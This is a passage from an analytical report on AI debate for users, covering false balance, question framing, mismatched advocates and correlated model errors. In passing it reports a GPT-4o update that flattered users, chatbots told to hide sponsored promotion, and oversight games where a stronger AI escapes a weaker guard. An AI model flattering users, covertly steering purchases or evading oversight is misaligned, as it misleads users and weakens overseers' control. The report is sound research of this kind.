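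None of these experiments tested an AI debate, but Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how one affects users' own beliefs. About 64% of the mainstream judges began with the right answer, and their accuracy rose by about seven points after the debates. They abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates, so they must have corrected a wrong one in about 15.5%. Judges who began right therefore had about a 13% chance of being talked out of their answer, while those who began wrong had about a 43% chance of correcting it.

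If those rates stayed the same on other questions, a debate would raise accuracy only where fewer than about 76% of users already knew the answer. On a question that 95% of users got right, a debate would lower that to about 84%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people are likely to hold widely shared beliefs more firmly than beliefs about homemade masks. The rates also come from only 34 people. But when nearly everyone starts out right, even if only a small share of them change their minds, they can outnumber all the users who are corrected. The danger is also greater when the belief that a debate unsettles has stronger evidence behind it.

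### Stating the weight of the evidence

Reporting both sides of climate change can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds 'bothsidesism' in journalism undermines science* (2022), which describes research by Megan Imundo and David Rapp. The pattern didn't depend on the source of the contrarian view. Journalists' usual remedy is to say where the weight of the evidence lies while still reporting the dissent. Imundo and Rapp tested this remedy and found that people gave climate change deniers less weight after reading a statement that stressed the broader consensus among experts.

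That is compatible with Koehler's result. Both of his groups saw the percentages, so his experiment shows that some distortion remains when people know the weight of expert opinion, but not how much worse it would be if they didn't. He also describes studies in which stating the weight of expert opinion reduced the effect of false balance but didn't always remove it. In one, Dixon and his colleagues found that the numbers better protected people's own beliefs about vaccines and autism when shown with a photograph of one or more scientists. A debate product could show a summary of expert opinion throughout the exchange, and should probably make it as noticeable as the advocates' messages.

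Another option is to give each side space in proportion to the number of experts who support it. Koehler suggests testing whether people would judge consensus better if they saw comments in that proportion, which for the carbon tax would mean about 46 in favour for each one against. This would work in an article but would undermine a debate, because an advocate with one message in 47 could not answer its opponent, and the user would be unlikely to find out if that advocate was right.

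A debate that gives each side equal room is therefore a poor default for questions on which the evidence is strong and most users are already right. A user who asks about vaccines and autism would probably do better with one accurate answer that gives the weight of the evidence and explains why some people believe in a link and what is wrong with their reasons. A critic could check the answer without having to argue for the link. If the user then asked for the best case for a link, the system could provide it along with the expert view.

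Giving both sides equal room is easier to justify where experts are divided. In Koehler's experiment, the two comments barely changed how much people thought experts agreed on the minimum wage, because the percentages already showed a split. Equal room is also easier to justify on questions of value, such as how much a country should spend on foreign aid, where evidence can inform an answer but can't settle it. A user who becomes less certain about such a question after hearing the other side may only have learned that reasonable people disagree.

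Many questions mix values and facts. "Should the government tax carbon?" depends partly on values, but 93% of Koehler's panel agreed that such a tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules. An advocate against the tax could accept that claim and still argue that the tax is unfair to people who have to drive to work. A debate on the broader question, with a note on what economists agree about, would let users hear this objection without making the economics look more doubtful than it is.

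## Who frames the proposition and chooses the sides

As the two versions of the carbon tax question show, a debate can only help a user choose among the answers it offers, so whoever writes the question decides a lot before the debate begins. Someone has to decide whether to present two sides at all, how to word the question, which answers to offer, and which side wins if neither proves its case.

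### One supplement, three questions

Suppose there is one good trial of the sleep supplement. For eight weeks, 100 healthy adults took it and another 100 took a placebo. The people on the supplement fell asleep 8 minutes sooner on average, and none of them had a serious side effect. A month's supply costs £30, and nobody has studied longer use.

| Question | Evidence that matters most | Side it favours |
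|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | An 8-minute improvement over a placebo | Yes |
| Is it worth the price? | About £1 a night for those 8 minutes | No, for most people |
| Is it safe to try? | No serious side effects in 100 people over eight weeks | Yes for a few nights, unclear for longer |

On the first question, the "no" advocate can object that hardly anyone would notice 8 minutes, but the "yes" advocate can reply that the question was only whether the supplement works. On the question of price, the "no" advocate can compare the supplement with free remedies, such as getting up at the same time every day. The verdict also depends on the user's budget, which the advocates won't know unless they ask.

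If none of 100 people had a serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would be alarming for a sleep aid. The word "try" in the safety question helps the "yes" advocate, because a few nights carry less risk than eight weeks. If the question were whether the supplement is safe to take every night for years, the "yes" advocate would have no evidence.

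All three verdicts can be right. The supplement works, most people shouldn't buy it, and a few nights of it are probably harmless. But a user who hears only the first debate may take "it works" as advice to buy. The seller could pay for that debate, with honest advocates and a correct verdict, and still mislead the user.

Wording can change decisions even when the facts are identical. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants preferred a health programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people to a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers told another group that 400 people would die under the certain option, only 22% chose it. If an advocate framed the numbers this way in a speech, the opponent could restate them the other way. Framing in the question is harder to undo because both advocates have to answer it. The debate experiments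 described earlier didn't vary a question's wording while keeping the evidence the same, so they don't show how much wording matters.

### When the right answer isn't on offer

If the question is whether people should take 1 mg or 5 mg of the supplement, both advocates will assume that it works. Neither gains by questioning this, just as two companies selling rival supplements won't tell a buyer that such products rarely help. A precise yes-or-no question avoids the problem because either the claim or its denial must be true. But the right answer may still leave out what the user needs. If the supplement helps only people with jet lag, a user who correctly concludes that it doesn't improve sleep in healthy adults in general won't learn that it would help after their next long flight.

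A system could add advocates for more answers. Carro and colleagues mention earlier variants of debate with several agents, but the experiments with human judges described so far offered two answers. By a rough calculation, users would be less accurate with more answers. If a user picks the right answer in 70% of two-sided debates, as judges did in the COVID-19 experiment, the right answer would win a knockout among four answers 49% of the time, because it has to win twice. With eight answers it would have to win three times, which it would do 34% of the time. Both rates are well above guessing (25% and 12.5%), but the user would still be wrong more often than not. Holding a separate yes-or-no debate on each of four answers is no better, since all four verdicts would be right only 24% of the time and the user might accept two answers that contradict each other.

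Whoever lists the possible answers can also bias the debate, because each answer gets an advocate. If the options are one capsule, two capsules, a capsule with magnesium, or nothing, three of the four advocates will argue for buying something.

A simpler remedy is to let the user answer "neither" and let an advocate argue that the question is bad. The original debate proposal allowed something close to this, because the two systems chose their own answers.

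### Who has to prove the case

An advocate against the supplement can argue that it doesn't work, or only that nobody has shown it does. The weaker argument is enough if the "yes" side has the burden of proof. Governments assign this burden differently even for similar products. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but it can generally sell a dietary supplement without doing so.

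Someone also has to decide how much proof is enough. If a user ends a debate 60% sure that the supplement works, the "yes" side wins under a "more likely than not" standard and loses under one that requires near certainty. The sensible standard depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A user might accept 60% when the only risk is wasting £30, but want far more than 97% confidence that a pill won't damage their liver.

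A small change in wording can shift the burden of proof without anyone noticing. "Is it safe?" can lead a user to look for proof of safety, while "Is it dangerous?" can lead them to look for proof of harm. If the only evidence is the eight-week trial, "not proven" is a reasonable answer to both, but a user could read it as a reason to avoid the supplement in the first case and as permission to take it in the second.

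### How researchers wrote the questions

Researchers avoided most of these problems by preparing the questions themselves. Carro and colleagues wrote their 100 pairs of true and false statements by hand. Developers train models to be truthful, so an advocate assigned a false statement might reinterpret it until it meant nearly the same as the true one, leaving the two sides in agreement. To prevent this, the researchers required each advocate to keep its argument consistent with the general belief behind its statement.

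Rahman and colleagues started with claims that experts had already checked and had GPT-4o assess them against six criteria. These included whether a false version would sound plausible, whether reliable sources could verify the claim, whether its style gave away the answer, and whether it would stay relevant over time. The researchers then chose the final 121 by hand.

Many real questions would fail these tests. When someone asks about a supplement that came out last month, there may be no reliable source, and the answer may soon change. There are also too many questions for people to prepare, since spending five minutes on each of a million questions would take more than 10,000 eight-hour workdays. And because a chatbot company has no answer key, it sees only which side the user picked, not whether a badly worded question misled them.

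### What developers treat as contested

AI companies already have rules for deciding which topics get more than one side, although they wrote them for a single assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, says that on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, a model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context without taking a stance, but it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. When a question has no valid opposing view, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should answer directly and avoid "false neutrality".

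When a topic has several significant views, the model should present the strongest arguments for each and give them attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them. Acceptance and evidence can conflict. Many people believe that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, but most academic economists reject this. A debate that gives both sides equal time departs from the proportional rule, but a user could still ask for one, because OpenAI also wants its models to argue for almost any point of view on request.

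*Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, says that Anthropic's model Claude should try to represent several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus", and should use neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones where possible. In a 2026 post about elections, Anthropic also says that it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, which is closer to a debate's equal time than OpenAI's proportional rule is. Both companies rely on principles and examples, so their models have to work out in each conversation whether a topic is settled.

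Businesses that build products on these models can change the defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the company acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic lets businesses turn off balanced perspectives, for instance in an app for debate practice. A supplement seller could try to have its chatbot treat the product's benefits as settled, although both companies also restrict deception.

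Publishing rules doesn't guarantee that models will follow them either. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, contrary to OpenAI's rules.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test for balance that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Anthropic wrote each pair from opposite political sides, and an AI grader compared how well a model engaged with both requests. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. But a model can score well by writing an equally good one-sided essay for each camp, so that no user hears both sides. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model, but in only 46% of its responses. Anthropic used mainly American topics, gave them all equal weight and acknowledged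 that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

### What governments require, and who objects

Russell Vought, who heads the White House budget office, has instructed US federal agencies to write two principles into their contracts for language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) carries out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

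Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and their staff must have a way to report violations. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the new principles for its own purchasing. Agencies can ask vendors for the results of bias tests, including paired political prompts like Anthropic's. They can also ask for a model's instructions for responding when information is contradictory or open to interpretation. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them, and they don't apply to the chatbots that companies offer the public.

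Vought's memo doesn't list contested or settled topics, but the executive order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma. China's government goes much further in choosing sides. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values".

Conservatives were the main force behind the American rules. According to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, Trump's order responded to concerns that AI models could undermine Republican and conservative causes. A critic on the left could answer that Trump took a side on a contested question by calling DEI a dogma in the order. The critic might also object to OpenAI's neutrality on affirmative action, arguing that balance favours existing inequalities. OpenAI concedes that its models may stay neutral on topics that some people consider morally wrong.

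Libertarians could object to any government defining neutrality, even if only through its contracts. Labeling euthanasia "contested" also offends people on both sides of that debate. Many religious conservatives believe euthanasia violates the right to life and would want it treated like slavery, as a question with one right answer. Some supporters of assisted dying think the right to choose is just as fundamental and would want the opposite answer treated as settled.

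Benj Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, made a criticism that doesn't depend on party. In its research on political bias, OpenAI promises a chatbot without bias "in any direction", but Edwards argued that the research's practical aim was to stop the chatbot from endorsing whatever politics the user brings, which is different from the objectivity the company claims.

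### Who should choose

Users seem well placed to choose the proposition and sides because only they know whether they care about price or safety, but they often build assumptions into their questions. Someone who asks "Why do doctors ignore this supplement?" assumes that it works and that doctors ignore it, and a system that found two advocates to explain why would reinforce both beliefs. Users also can't ask for an answer they don't know exists, such as sleep apnoea as an explanation for tiredness, and may never request a debate about a belief they have no reason to doubt.

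The assistant's developer can correct loaded questions, but it may have a commercial interest in the answer, and any slant in its rules affects all its users at once. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. But the company still writes the specification, so outsiders can influence the choice of contested topics only as far as it allows.

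Another AI could write the question for both advocates at almost no cost, but it would have to recognise a fair one, and AI systems can disagree about fairness. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 graded the same answers for even-handedness, they agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for pairs of human graders. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An AI with the same habit might prefer a bland question to a useful one. High agreement between AI graders is limited reassurance, because they may share blind spots.

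The system trying to persuade the user is the worst choice to frame the proposition, because it can pick a question on which it happens to be right. Suppose a politician's AI adviser wants to discredit a loyal aide who once had an innocent lunch with a rival. It could propose a debate on whether the lunch took place. The "yes" side would rightly win, and the politician might conclude that the aide was disloyal, although nobody had debated that.

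A public or elected body would have more legitimacy than a company, but it couldn't word individual questions, and its members might protect the government that appointed them or the majority that elected them. Even an independent body could make mistakes by following expert consensus. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and a body that treated this as settled would have refused a debate on whether bacteria cause them. A public or elected body would be better suited to setting general rules, such as requiring a debate when a company's chatbot recommends the company's own product, and to hearing appeals about topics that a developer has classed as settled.

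Dividing the job is probably safest. The user would ask in their own words, and a separate system would suggest a few versions of the question, including a broader one. Each advocate could then object to the wording or propose another answer before the debate began. In the supplement case, the "no" advocate would have a strong reason to ask that the question include price. The separate system would still have to look for assumptions that suit both advocates, such as the idea that the supplement works at some dose, because neither would object to those.

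## When one advocate is stronger than the other

Even if the question is worded fairly, a debate isn't fair when one advocate argues much better than the other. The supplement's seller could use an agent tuned on thousands of sales conversations, while a free general-purpose assistant argued against buying. The harm from this gap depends on how much arguing for the truth helps an advocate, and on whether the same interest always has the stronger advocate.

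### A toy model

Researchers often measure the gap with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If advocate A has rating R_A and advocate B has rating R_B, then

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a 200-point lead gives the stronger side a 76% chance.

Suppose arguing for the true answer is worth an extra 100 points. Between equal advocates, the true side wins 64% of the time. If the false side's advocate is 200 points stronger, the true side wins only 36% of the time, and if the true side's advocate is 200 points stronger, it wins about 85%. When chance decides which side gets the stronger advocate, the true side wins about 60% of debates, only slightly less than the 64% it wins between equal advocates.

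The result is very different if the seller always has the better advocate. The table assumes that half of the seller's claims are true.

| Seller's lead (points) | Seller wins when its claim is true | Seller wins when its claim is false | Seller wins overall | User is right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| 200 | 85% | 64% | 74% | 60% |
| 400 | 95% | 85% | 90% | 55% |

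With a 200-point lead, users are right 60% of the time whether the lead always belongs to the seller or changes hands at random. A company that checked only average accuracy would see no difference. But when the lead always belongs to the seller, most mistakes favour the seller, and users who ask about a useless supplement decide to buy it 64% of the time instead of 36%.

A user who knew the size of the gap could allow for it, but few users would know it. If the seller has a 200-point lead, a verdict in its favor means its claim has only a 57% chance of being true, while a verdict against it means the claim has a 70% chance of being false.

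### What the truth is worth in real debates

The 100 points are an assumption. Running the formula backwards gives a rough idea of how many points the truth was worth in the experiments with human judges, where the two advocates were evenly matched.

| Debates | Judges right | Worth of the truth (points) | True side's chance against an advocate 200 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | about 350 | 70% |
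| COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 70% | about 150 | 43% |
| Little-known technologies (Carro and colleagues) | 58% | about 50 | 30% |
| Detective stories (Liu and colleagues) | 51% | under 10 | 25% |

These values include the effect of what the judges already knew. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right 63% of the time before the debate, which accounts for about 95 of the 150 points. Being on the true side helped most where an advocate could quote a passage the judge couldn't see, and least where both sides interpreted the same facts. On questions of interpretation, even a modest gap in skill could therefore outweigh the advantage of arguing for the truth.

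Khan and colleagues also used AI judges to measure directly how much arguing for the right answer helps a debater. They held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with various aids to persuasion, and rated each one separately on arguing for the right answer and for the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters.

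The study's figures for judges' accuracy, however, come from debates between copies of one model, as do those in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), so they are weak evidence about debates between different models. Suppose a weak debater is 50 points stronger when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood, and that this gap is 150 points for a debater that is 200 points stronger overall. The judge then picks the truth 57% of the time with two copies of the weak debater and 70% of the time with two copies of the strong one. If the strong debater argues for a falsehood against the weak one, the judge picks the truth only 36% of the time.

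### When the judge falls behind

A user may also be much less capable than both advocates. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of gap using four games in which a weaker AI model, the guard, tried to supervise a stronger one. The guard had to find the killer in the party game Mafia, spot a hidden flaw in a computer program, stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, or pick the right answer after a debate. They estimated the guard's chance of success when the stronger model was 400 points ahead on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply.

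| Game | Guard's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Escape from a company | 9.4% |

Debate's rate of 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. That rate makes debate look much safer than the other games, but a player who guesses in those almost never wins. The estimates already allow for help from intermediate models, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one until the chain reaches the strongest.

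More encouragingly, judges in the debates did better as their general ability rose, and were hardly easier to mislead when the debaters had greater general ability. Engels and colleagues conclude that a model specialising in oversight might stay effective against very persuasive debaters. But users may not improve in the same way, because a person's ability doesn't rise with each new generation of AI.

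The 400-point estimates are uncertain because the models in the experiments spanned only 274 points, so the researchers extended their fitted lines beyond the data, and because they used only 20 questions from each of four sets. Both debaters in a match were the same model, so the experiments don't show what happens when the debaters differ in strength.

### A seller's agent against a free assistant

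In commercial settings, one side has an obvious reason to invest in its advocate. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well an AI can sell without an opponent. They asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose one book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling participants, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page and others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

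Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column of the table gives the share of those books that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
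| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

With the warning and labels, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot.

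The techniques most closely linked to participants choosing a sponsored book made the other books look worse. The chatbots described the other books flatly or with caveats, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored one. Salvi and colleagues didn't assign these techniques at random, so the link may not be causal. Still, it suggests that an opposing advocate could help by describing the other books properly, though the experiment didn't include one.

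The results also give some hope that a free assistant could compete. The researchers found no significant differences in persuasion among the five models, including the openly available DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. But only about 80 people talked to each model under each set of instructions, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 points. The chatbots' instructions clearly made a large difference, and an ordinary assistant has no instructions to argue against a purchase.

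A real seller would have further advantages. It could match products to customers, whereas the experiment promoted books at random. It would also know about unpublished trials, complaints and refunds that an outside assistant couldn't see, so even an opponent that argued very well might not mention, for example, that a third of customers had asked for their money back.

### Who would pay for the opponent

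In the toy model, a 200-point lead raises the share of users who buy a useless supplement from 36% to 64%. If 100,000 people ask about it and the seller makes £10 on each sale, the lead earns the seller an extra £280,000. The supplement costs £30, so the lead costs users £840,000 in total, or an average of £8.40 each. Although users together lose more than the seller gains, no individual user would pay to develop a stronger opposing advocate to save £8.40.

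A rival seller might pay for one, but its advocate would have no reason to mention that such supplements rarely help.

### Do people notice that their agent is weaker?

In several recent experiments, AI agents of unequal strength bargained on people's behalf. Bargaining differs from debate because an agent wins by getting a good price rather than by convincing a listener, but the experiments show how a gap in ability can leave the person with the weaker agent worse off.

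In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products such as cars and electronics, each playing both buyer and seller. Stronger models generally got better prices in both roles, but the seller's model mattered more. Against a weak seller (GPT-3.5), the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 points. Against a weak buyer, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 points. This may be partly because only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. If so, giving the user's advocate the seller's records would help more than making the advocate stronger.

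In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each a budget of $100, and let the agents bargain without further instructions. In two of the four versions of the market, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest.

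For the same item, an Opus agent sold for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. Haiku sold one broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Yet people rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no reliable difference to prices.

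The participants were employees of the company that makes the models, so they may have been unusually easy to please. They also judged finished deals, whereas the user of a debate would read both advocates' arguments. That user might still mistake a weak advocate for a weak case. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was weak arguments from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

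A more capable model can be a weaker advocate for its side. In the simulated supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini earned buyers an expected $2,782, compared with $2,059 for GPT-5.2, even after counting its failed and irrational deals. The more capable models tended to reach balanced splits. A strong general assistant might likewise concede too much in a debate unless its developers trained it to press its side.

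### Will persuasive power concentrate?

Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI persuaders outperformed champion debaters, describe two ways such systems could give more influence to people who are already powerful. Large companies, campaigns and governments could pay for the most capable systems and the widest deployment. If everyone instead had equal access, power could pass to the companies that build the systems, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

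Equal access to models would only keep the side with more money from having a stronger advocate. A model developer that also sold supplements could still train both advocates to criticize supplements too gently.

But the same researchers suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals, and could leave people better informed, since AI persuades largely by supplying facts. They add that this depends on the facts being accurate, and that accuracy varied widely among the models they tested. The most persuasive model may matter less than the one that reaches the most people, because exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness does. That favours whoever owns the app or shop where the conversation happens.

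Wide access also helps only if people use it well. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three with several kinds of AI help. More people preferred an adviser that made recommendations (44%) than a delegate that acted for them (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. People could ignore an adviser's good recommendations, and users could likewise ignore an excellent opposing advocate.

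Access to an AI advocate could narrow the gap between a company and its critics, but the evidence doesn't show that it would close the gap. It seems most likely to make the two sides equal when the relevant facts are public and both sides use similar models, and least likely when the company controls both the data and the place where the user asks.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to run both advocates on the same model. In the tournament among debaters, the underlying model was the best predictor of persuasiveness, so matching the models would probably remove much of the gap. Some of it would remain, because Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. The advocate for the truth would therefore be stronger when the model's own view is right and weaker when it is wrong.

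Companies could measure the gap before launch by having the advocates debate each question twice, switching sides, so that neither benefits from getting the easier answers. If arguing for the truth gives a 100-point advantage, an advocate that is 100 points stronger would win about 63 of 100 such debates, which is enough to distinguish it from an equal. That lead would cancel the truth's advantage whenever the stronger advocate argued for a falsehood.

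Word and speed limits are the handicaps with the best evidence, since they erased the AI's lead over coached debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, and both ratings fell by about 12 points out of 100. Limits weaken an advocate that relies on volume but do less against one that chooses its points better. In the tournament, every debater was limited to 150 words per argument, and some were still much more persuasive than others.

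A company could instead help the weaker advocate by letting it draft many arguments and submit the one that a judge model rates most convincing. The strongest debaters in the tournament were better at choosing evidence, so extra drafts may not be enough.

A regulator could charge sellers a fee for each product their chatbots recommend and use the money to fund an independent opponent for those chatbots, as many courts provide lawyers for defendants who can't pay. The seller shouldn't choose the opponent, since it would have an incentive to pick a weak one. The opponent would also need access to the evidence, so the regulator could require the seller to put its trial results, complaints and refund rates in a file that both advocates can quote.

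Salvi and colleagues suggest simpler measures that don't require an opponent, including separating recommendations from commercial aims and letting outsiders audit a chatbot's instructions. These could protect people who would never sit through a debate, but users wouldn't learn from them what is wrong with a product.

Whoever funds the opposing advocate has to choose between one that is equally skilled and one that is independent. Two copies of the same model are equally capable, but their shared developer can prevent both from saying certain things. Advocates from rival developers are more independent, but one of them will probably be stronger.

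## When both advocates come from the same model

Researchers usually put one model on both sides of an AI debate, as Rahman and colleagues did with GPT-4o and Carro and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.5. A company would have good reasons to do the same, since it would pay for and test only one model, and the advocates would be about equally strong. But two copies of a model have the same knowledge gaps. If the model never learned that the sleep supplement interferes with a common blood-pressure medicine, neither advocate can warn the user.

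### How often both advocates miss the same fact

Suppose each advocate misses a decisive fact like this one on 20% of questions. If their misses are independent, both miss it on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. If their misses are identical, both miss it on 20%, and the second advocate adds no knowledge. For anything in between,

chance that both miss = 0.04 + 0.16 × r

where r is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical.

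Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this correlation for recent models on test questions with checkable answers. When one model answered the same questions several times, its errors correlated at 0.80 between attempts, compared with 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. Chen also compared models from the same vendor with models from different vendors, on an easier mix of tests. The table applies the formula to these correlations.

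| The two advocates | Correlation of errors | Both miss the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 4% |
| Different models of similar accuracy | 0.42 | 11% |
| Models from different vendors | 0.46 | 11% |
| Different models from one vendor | 0.53 | 12% |
| One model run twice | 0.80 | 17% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 20% |

Replacing the second copy with a different model would cut shared misses from 17% to about 11%, but the choice of vendor would matter much less. On a harder test, models' errors had a correlation of 0.40 within a vendor and 0.38 across vendors, which changes shared misses by less than half a percentage point. These errors were on exam-style questions, so they are only a rough guide to the facts an advocate would overlook in an argument.

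The user would see a lively debate in every row of the table. The advocates would argue about the size of the trial and the price, and the user would have no way to tell from the exchange that both had overlooked the blood-pressure medicine.

The table is also too optimistic about debates with assigned sides. The warning about the medicine helps only the "no" advocate, so the user hears it only when that advocate knows about it, which is 80% of the time however different the two models are. To benefit from the second model's knowledge, a company could ask both models to list the relevant facts before assigning sides, then give both advocates the combined list. The warning would then be missing only if neither model had listed it.

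### How much a different vendor helps

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions on a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

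Being from the same company raised two models' agreement by only 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others' mistakes about 5.5 points more often. A Google model and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A company would have gained almost no independence by pairing those two models.

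Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after adjusting for their accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. If two models with that accuracy match on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also takes into account which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they give each option. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend, so shared blind spots may become more common as advocates improve.

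Similarity would also be a problem if a third model judged the debate. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Meta model 67% correct, although the Meta model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

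Chatbot users also ask open-ended questions, and models may share more failures on those. Chen gave a large group of models 79 graduate-level science questions. In multiple-choice form, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without the options, every model failed on the same 10.

Models agree even more closely in their forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. A user who asked three companies' chatbots whether house prices would fall might mistake their similar answers for three independent opinions.

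The likely causes are in how companies build their models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, points out that companies train on overlapping public text, start from common base models and evaluate their models on the same tests. It cites research in which combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

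*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But on 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models had the right answer. A vote overrules a model that is right when most others are wrong, but in a debate that model could cite the relevant article. This would only work if that model were one of the two advocates, and a company can't tell in advance which model will be right.

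### Arguing against the model's own view

When two copies of a model take opposite sides, one has to argue against the model's own view. Carro and colleagues found in a 2025 experiment that models do this less persuasively. To establish each model's view, they asked every question five times and then reworded it. They kept the 145 of 300 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers.

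Arguments against a model's own view nevertheless got better marks for quality. They included more evidence and more attacks on the opposing case. The researchers mention that liars often tell longer, more elaborate stories, which can seem better, but they doubt that the comparison holds for AI. They also describe their measure of a model's beliefs as weak. An AI judge decided the debates, and a human listener might give more weight to the extra evidence.

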